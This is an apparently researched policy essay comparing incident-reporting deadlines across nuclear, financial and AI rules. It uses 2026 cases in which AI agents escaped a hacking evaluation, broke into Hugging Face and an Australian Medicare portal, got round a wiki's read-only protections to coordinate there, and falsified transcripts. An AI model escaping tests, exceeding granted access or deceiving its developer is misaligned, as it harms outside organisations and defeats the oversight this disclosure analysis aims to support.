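Suppose a company discovers an intrusion on a Monday and decides two weeks later that it is material. Under the American rule, its disclosure is due that Friday, 18 days after the discovery. Under NIS2, it would have had to give an early warning on the first Tuesday and a notification on the first Thursday. The American rule is not necessarily worse, because investors need to know how much an incident will cost, and a company can't tell them on the first day. But a countdown that starts so late is no use to an engineer who needs to save a log.

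### The periods compared

| Rule | What starts the clock | First notice | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear emergency (US) | Indications of an exceeded action level, for the declaration | 15 minutes to declare, then 15 minutes to tell state and county and at most an hour to tell the NRC | 60 days after discovery, if the event also meets the written-report rule |
| Unplanned reactor shutdown (US) | The shutdown | 4 hours | 60 days after discovery |
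| Medical device maker (US) | Awareness of a reportable event | 30 days, or 5 working days for urgent cases | The same report, with supplements |
| Hospital (US) | Awareness of a death or serious injury | 10 working days | The same report, with supplements |
| Regulation SCI (US) | A responsible manager's reasonable basis to conclude that an event occurred | Immediately, then in writing within 24 hours | 5 business days after resolution and closure |
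| DORA (EU) | Classification as major, and awareness | 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness | A month after the latest intermediate report |
| Automated driving (US) | Notice of a serious crash, verified or not | 5 days | The same report, with updates |
| NIS2 (EU) | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours, then a notification by 72 hours | A month after the notification |
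| SEC disclosure (US) | A finding that the incident is material | 4 business days | An amendment when missing facts become available |

Only the nuclear emergency rule sets a time limit for declaring an emergency. The other rules concern notification, so a company could meet them without promptly opening a record, although it would struggle to meet the four-hour and 24-hour limits that way. DORA and NIS2 are therefore not precedents for a 30-minute declaration deadline.

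Reporting deadlines differ at least as much in when they start as in how long they run. A nuclear-style clock would have started on 27 June 2026, the day of OpenAI's alert, if the company had listed unauthorised movement through its network as a threshold. A clock like that of Regulation SCI would have started once the responders told a responsible manager what they had found, and they may not have done so. A clock based on materiality might not have started until after the break-in at Hugging Face. The choice of starting point would have mattered much more than shortening the period from four hours to one.

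### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

Ortega argues that rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research are good templates for AI because the worst accidents in these fields could all kill thousands of people within months. He accepts that AI systems available in March 2025 did not appear to pose much danger of that kind. If AI systems become that dangerous, his argument supports taking AI incidents as seriously as nuclear ones. It doesn't show that the same procedures would work for AI. That depends more on what staff can observe and who can help them.

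Nuclear engineers can set thresholds in advance because they know which temperatures, pressures and radiation levels indicate trouble. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning gives a much less certain signal, and two reviewers may disagree about it. Some events are easier to define, such as an agent contacting a forbidden address, creating an administrator account or reading a password file outside its task. In their AI criteria, Gomez and colleagues include a short list of triggers for immediate escalation, modelled on the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that countries must always report. A developer could start with a similar list of a dozen observable events and leave the rest to judgement. Unlike reactor thresholds, which rest on unchanging physics, the list would need revising as agents found new ways to cause harm.

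Plants also have licensed operators in the control room at all hours, and one person on shift has the authority to declare an emergency. Staff practise in drills, and the NRC tracks how often they classify emergencies and notify the authorities accurately and on time, both in drills and in real events. It expects a plant to succeed at least 90% of the time. OpenAI's researchers had other jobs, and nothing in its published account suggests that its on-call staff had rehearsed deciding whether an evaluation had broken its own limits. A developer that adopted the 15-minute deadline without the rota and the drills would usually miss it.

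The NRC stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, where they can enter the control room and read the records. Few AI developers have anyone comparable. The outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November 2026 have access by agreement and can't order the company to do anything. However, Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) reports a staff proposal that could cut the NRC's direct inspection hours by 38%. In July the agency also proposed letting all types of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, with more flexible planning zones, as part of a wider reform (NRC, 2026).

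Most importantly, the people whom a nuclear plant notifies have the authority and capability, according to the NRC, to take predetermined measures at once to protect the public, such as telling residents to shelter. The 15-minute deadline matters because they can act immediately. No public body has a comparable plan for an agent that has escaped a test environment, so an AI developer can't justify the same deadline by citing the nuclear rule. It has to set its own, based on what an early declaration would protect, such as an outside company that could cancel its passwords.

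An AI incident is easier to declare than a nuclear emergency, because opening a software record causes almost no disruption, while a nuclear emergency can alarm a whole county. But the most important similarity is that both a reactor and an AI system can still cause harm after they are shut down. A reactor keeps producing heat, at first around 6 or 7% of its full power, and needs cooling for a long time, so operators never treat a shutdown as the end of an event. An AI system that has stopped producing output may have left behind scripts that are still running, stolen credentials or copies of itself, and its developer often has no instrument that shows them.

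### Do short deadlines improve outcomes?

There is very little direct evidence that deadlines prevent harm. The nuclear industry's drill figures measure whether staff meet the 15-minute deadline, not whether meeting it prevents harm. American plants have had few serious emergencies since 1979, so there are almost no cases to compare. The reforms after Three Mile Island also changed training, equipment and supervision as well as reporting, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the deadline.

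The best quantitative study of a related question is Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). US states adopted disclosure laws at different times, which allowed the researchers to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. This is some evidence that telling affected people helps them protect themselves. The study compares having a law with having none, so it doesn't show whether a three-day deadline works better than a 30-day one. Customers who can cancel a card can also protect themselves more easily than most victims of an escaped agent.

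The four case histories suggest different lessons. Earlier escalation would very probably have saved Knight a great deal of money, and an honest warning after Hamilton might have changed how the Tyler centre treated its first accident. Cruise met its deadlines but still misled the regulator. A shorter declaration deadline does not appear to be the one missing safeguard in any of these cases.

After years of experience, regulators have also extended the deadlines or narrowed the scope of several reporting duties, as NHTSA did for crashes and the NRC proposes to do for minor plant events. Their reasons have more to do with the burden of reporting than with proof that fast reports were useless. The NRC's reasoning would still justify a short deadline wherever someone needs to act on the information quickly. After an AI system is shut down, those people are usually the developer's own staff.

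An AI company could produce better evidence than any of these fields has, because it can run many rehearsals cheaply. It could stage harmless versions of an agent breaking a limit, give some teams 30 minutes to declare an incident and let others confirm it first, then compare how many teams lost a log, missed a second copy of the agent or approved a bad restart. Staff would behave somewhat differently if they suspected a drill. The drills would also have to include false alarms, or the teams that always declared an incident would look better than they are.

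## When the duty to tell outsiders begins

Reporting laws can give a company a reason to put off declaring an incident. If it must tell a regulator within 72 hours of learning about one, a dated record with "incident" in its title looks like proof of when it learned. A cautious lawyer might ask the engineers to write "anomaly" until they understand the event, hoping to delay the start of the reporting period. Whether this works depends on how each law words the starting point and whether it covers the event at all. Probably none of the reporting laws covered most of the AI incidents of 2026.

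### What starts each period

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal research service, they must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If a developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

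The reporting section does not define discovery or mention a company's own declaration of an incident. A developer that knew its model had killed someone would therefore not delay its duty to report by leaving the incident record unopened. But the duty depends on discovering a *critical safety incident*, and the law defines most of those by their results. The developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when it had confirmed both an injury and the model's part in it, in which case a slow investigation would delay the duty to report.

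New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, leaves less room for this argument. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a developer must tell the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one has. With only the first condition, a company could gain time by not deciding. The second depends on what its staff know, whatever they call the event. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

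*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois' SB 315 also allows 72 hours and takes effect at the beginning of 2027. The paper does not say whether the period starts at a determination or at a reasonable belief. That starting point would decide whether a company could benefit from delay.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The article gives no number of days, but the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines that run from the moment the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The Next Web reports that the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also allows two days for a serious and irreversible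 disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

The EU's data protection authorities treat a company as "aware" of a breach under the GDPR once it is reasonably certain that one has affected personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. If the AI Office reads the code the same way, a company will have some time to check an alert, but not enough to finish its inquiry.

Article 73 of the AI Act sets separate reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. Because of the digital omnibus, these deadlines will probably matter little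 before December 2027.

An engineer may know about an incident for days before a manager does, and the AI laws leave it unclear whose knowledge counts. American health privacy rules treat a breach of medical data as discovered as soon as any member of staff knows of it, other than the person who committed it, or as soon as the organisation would have found it with reasonable diligence. Under a similar test for AI incidents, a company could not delay its duty to report by keeping its managers uninformed or by failing to look.

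None of these rules gives a company a good reason to delay the internal record. A company can declare an incident because an agent broke a security policy, before it has any reason to believe that someone was harmed. It can note in the record that nobody has yet decided whether the law requires a report. If a regulator later asks when the company learned each fact, the company can answer from dated entries. Without them, the regulator may count the reporting deadline from the first alert in the logs.

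For example, when OpenAI staff opened a record on 5 July 2026, the company did not yet understand the wider implications of the agents' activity, as it later wrote. The attack on Hugging Face had not happened yet, so the record could hardly have started the legal period for reporting it. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard. If so, OpenAI gave notice within about a day of making the link, well within the five days the code allows.

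### Incidents that fall outside the definitions

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- access to a model's weights, or a change to them, without authorisation and with death or bodily injury as the result
- harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the law reserves for dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, to which Gluck's summary adds loss of property
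- deception by a model to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

According to Gluck, New York uses the same definition. Fischer and Presta describe Illinois' definition as essentially the same and conclude that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met it. The agents at OpenAI copied private code from Hugging Face and took over parts of OpenAI's own network, but nobody has reported an injury.

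Only the fourth kind requires no actual harm, so it is the most likely to cover an escaped agent. Agents involved in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of some transcripts, which at least resembles deception of a developer. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but the evaluation in this case tested hacking skills. A regulator would still have to show that the falsified passages raised the risk of a catastrophe, and a company could reasonably argue that they did not.

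The EU's definition is wider in some ways but is still based on results. Article 3(49) of the AI Act covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding.

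Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report an escaped agent. The main federal law against hacking is little help, because prosecutors must prove that someone intended the unauthorised access. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. A federal standard could also change what companies report to California, because SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of its own rule, even if that standard does not require reports to the state.

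### One invented event under every rule

Suppose a large American developer is testing an unreleased frontier model. The developer is subject to all three state laws and has signed the EU code. Times are in UTC.

- Monday 11 January 2027, 09:00: an engineer halts the test because an agent has reached the internet.
- Monday, 09:30: the incident lead opens a provisional record.
- Wednesday 13 January, 15:00: logs show that the agent broke into a server at a furniture factory in Germany and changed a settings file. The developer warns the factory.
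- Wednesday 20 January, 11:00: the factory telephones to say that a saw started unexpectedly and badly injured a worker's hand.
- Monday 1 February: the developer's engineers confirm that the changed file caused the accident.

| Rule | Report due for the break-in, known on 13 January | Report due for the injury, reported by the factory on 20 January |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None, unless the agent's conduct meets the deception test | 4 February, or 21 January at 11:00 if others are in imminent danger |
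| RAISE Act | None, with the same exception | 23 January at 11:00, or 21 January at 11:00 if others are in imminent danger |
| SB 315 | Probably none | Probably 23 January |
| EU code | 18 January, if this is a serious cybersecurity breach | 4 February |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay, if this is a serious incident and the Act covers the test | Without undue delay, if the Act covers the test |
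| AI Act, Article 73 | None, because the model is not a high-risk system | None, for the same reason |
| US federal law | No clear duty | No clear duty |

The developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 1 February, when its engineers confirmed the cause, which would make its Californian report due on 16 February. In New York, the telephone call would probably be enough to establish a reasonable belief, so the report would still be due on 23 January, 24 days earlier. The provisional record of 11 January does not change any of these dates.

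The first report would go to the AI Office, but only if the break-in counts as serious. None of the rules in the table requires the developer to warn the factory. Under SB 53, reports go to a state office and are exempt from California's public records law. That office or the attorney general may share them with other American officials, but the law doesn't provide for sharing them with a German factory owner. Other laws might require a warning if the agent had copied personal data.

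The factory telephoned because it knew from the warning whom to call. Without the warning, the developer might never have heard about the injury, and the periods in the right-hand column might never have started. A law that counts these periods from discovery therefore puts a heavier burden on a company that warns the people affected than on one that says nothing.

### The German wiki

Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Four researchers published an account of the takeover on 4 September. They counted 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe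 de OpenAI* (2026). The agents stored results on the wiki and left answers and hints for later agents. Some also tried to exploit the site's security flaws.

OpenAI confirmed its role the next day. It had not told the public before, although Reuters reported that its leaders had known for weeks. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said it had treated the wiki activity as a case of misalignment, like others it had already shared, while it had handled the Hugging Face attack under its procedure for security incidents. CNA reports that OpenAI did not consider the wiki activity a security incident.

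This view has some merit, because the wiki was almost unused and nobody has identified any serious damage. But according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, the agents had permission only to read the site, and they got round its protections to write to it. Under the NIST definition, a breach of security policy is enough to count as an incident. "Misalignment" describes why an agent behaved as it did, and "security incident" describes what happened to a computer system, so one event can be both. OpenAI's choice of label affected whether people outside the company heard about it.

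A developer can avoid this by deciding whom to notify based on whose system the agent touched. The label would then affect only which of its own teams investigates.

### The report to Brussels

On 7 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about the wiki. ABC Color reports that he would not say when it had arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", or whether it reported before the researchers published.

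It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Commission did not name the article that applied. Nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and agent messages on a disused wiki are hard to count as serious harm to property. Hennis, who writes for a training company, thinks the code made it easier to report anyway, because its signatories recognise that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Relying on a narrow reading of the law would also have looked bad just after OpenAI had promised to disclose more.

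Hennis also found that the code refers three times to "near misses", a term the AI Act does not use. A signatory must consider near misses when it identifies risks, and may have to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model because of them. OpenAI might therefore have to take the wiki into account under the code even if it did not have to report it, provided that it kept a record of it.

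### What the EU is investigating

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some about safety and model monitoring. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. It had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

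Mondaq explains that a request for information is a preliminary step, although several outlets called this an investigation, and that a company can be fined for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission may evaluate the model itself. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. Fines can reach 3% of annual sales.

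Both companies may argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the Commission would not apply the rules during a test, but would apply them if the model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. According to the article, this broad reading will probably lead to disputes in court.

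If the official is right, a developer can't tell on the day of a halt whether the Act applies. It first has to find out where the agent went, which an incident lead would ask the team to investigate anyway. If the companies are right, Article 55 would not cover a break-in by an unreleased model, however serious. The code would then be the only European instrument that sets a deadline in days for reporting one, and companies sign the code voluntarily.

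### Medicare: 54 days to discover, 29 to tell

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it had already failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November.

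OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after finding it in the review of old logs that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, at 2:42 a.m. in eastern Australia, 83 days after the break-in. The first 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in, so a duty to report that starts at discovery would not have shortened them. For the remaining 29 days, OpenAI knew about the break-in but the agency didn't.

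No deadline in the AI laws clearly applied. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and nobody was injured. If the break-in had met California's definition, the report would have been due on 27 August, but it would have gone to an office in California. A 72-hour rule like New York's would have required a report by 15 August, again to a state regulator.

AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying OpenAI took "way too long". He also criticised how it gave notice, which was by email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff found the message in a routine check almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day, more than five days after the email arrived. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September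 and the public on 24 September.

The Australian agency thus caused some of the later delay. But OpenAI could have phoned, or contacted the government's cybersecurity agency, which the portal's operator did not inform until 15 September. A log entry of "notified Services Australia, 10 September" would have been true even though nobody there had read the message. A company should count an organisation as notified only when someone there has replied.

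OpenAI's email was fairly complete. It described the flaw, listed what the agent had read and offered supporting evidence. The agency still wanted to check the flaw for itself, and officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. OpenAI's extra weeks of investigation therefore saved the recipients little work. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI has since apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. If it had done so on 13 August and the agency had reacted just as slowly, the portal would have gone offline four weeks earlier.

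### OpenAI's own timetable

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September in response to criticism over the wiki. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited to report several cases together. The oldest of the six cases it published that day dated from October 2025, about 11 months earlier.

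Once an employee has flagged a case, it goes into one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure, with little further work | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, which may involve notifying third parties | None |

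The first two targets are fairly short, and CNA reports that OpenAI intends to publish even when it has not fully explained the behaviour, which is the right principle for an early report. But Gulf News does not say when the six or 12 days begin. If they begin when the teams choose a track, a case could wait for weeks before that without missing a target. OpenAI could make this clear by counting from the day an employee flags the case and publishing that date.

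The framework sets no target for the cases most likely to have hurt someone else. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face case would have been on the third track, and the Medicare break-in probably would have been too, since it affected a third party. An Australian official who read about the framework on 18 September asked a colleague which category applied and whether OpenAI would make the break-in public. By then, Services Australia staff had known about the break-in for about a week, and the government had not told the public.

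OpenAI has a good reason to publish such cases slowly, because a hurried report could reveal a flaw the victim hasn't repaired and invite other attackers. That reason doesn't apply to a private warning. People who find software flaws usually tell the maker privately at once, then wait, commonly for 90 days, before they publish. The third track likewise needs a short deadline for telling the affected organisation and a longer one for telling everyone else.

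Other companies have also been slow to tell the public. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and that Google disclosed this almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

### At once, or once confident

On 13 October, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that his country and others had asked the main AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could follow events in real time. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, replied two days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* quotes him as saying that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation immediately "when we're confident that we've identified something". He didn't specify a number of hours and said OpenAI was waiting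 to see whether Singapore would.

Lehane argued that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know as soon as OpenAI does. He supported common rules that would still let each government choose its own deadline. This is a fair description of the problem, and Britain's experience with data breaches shows that a regulator can receive too many early reports. But a company can't know in advance what a small business or a foreign hospital would prefer, and an organisation that doesn't yet know about a break-in can't ask for faster notice.

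The two positions may be closer than they sound, because "confident" can refer to different facts. A developer may be confident within an hour that its agent logged in to someone else's server, but need a month to learn everything the agent did there. If OpenAI means confidence that the login happened, its policy nearly matches Singapore's request. But in the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August and, by its own account, waited for its investigation to finish, so in practice it meant confidence about everything the agent did.

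Staged reporting would give each side most of what it wants. The developer sends a short early notice that says what it doesn't yet know, then fuller reports as it learns more. European banks and infrastructure operators already report this way, as do signatories of the EU code, who follow a first report with updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. SB 53 allows a developer to amend its first report, which makes it less risky to send an incomplete one.

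An early notice has to be useful, or the recipient will treat it as another doubtful tip. In the factory example, the developer's notice of 13 January could give the time of the login, the account the agent used and the name of the file it changed. The developer could also ask the factory to keep its logs and check its machines, and provide a 24-hour telephone number. It would also say that it did not yet know why the agent had done this. An engineer could write all of that from the first entries of the incident record, before anyone had found the cause.

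Some early notices will be wrong. A developer may name the wrong server, or alarm a company whose system the agent contacted but never entered. Small organisations may pay for an investigation that finds nothing. To limit the harm, a developer can send a notice only when its logs show an unauthorised action on an identifiable outside system. If the notice is mistaken, the developer can retract it promptly, as American nuclear plants do. OpenAI's review of old logs has led to notices to more than 100 organisations, so a developer also needs to mark which notices are urgent.

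Staged reporting would have helped most in the Medicare case, where OpenAI knew enough to send a first notice about four weeks before it wrote. It would not have helped in the wiki case, because OpenAI had decided that the event did not call for disclosure, and a company won't send even a first notice if it thinks the rule doesn't apply. The state laws have the same weakness. New York could shorten its deadline from 72 hours to 24 and still receive no report of an agent that breaks into a foreign government's website and injures nobody. A legislature that wants to hear about such cases would have to change which incidents are reportable, for example to include any unauthorised action on an outsider's system, before choosing a deadline.
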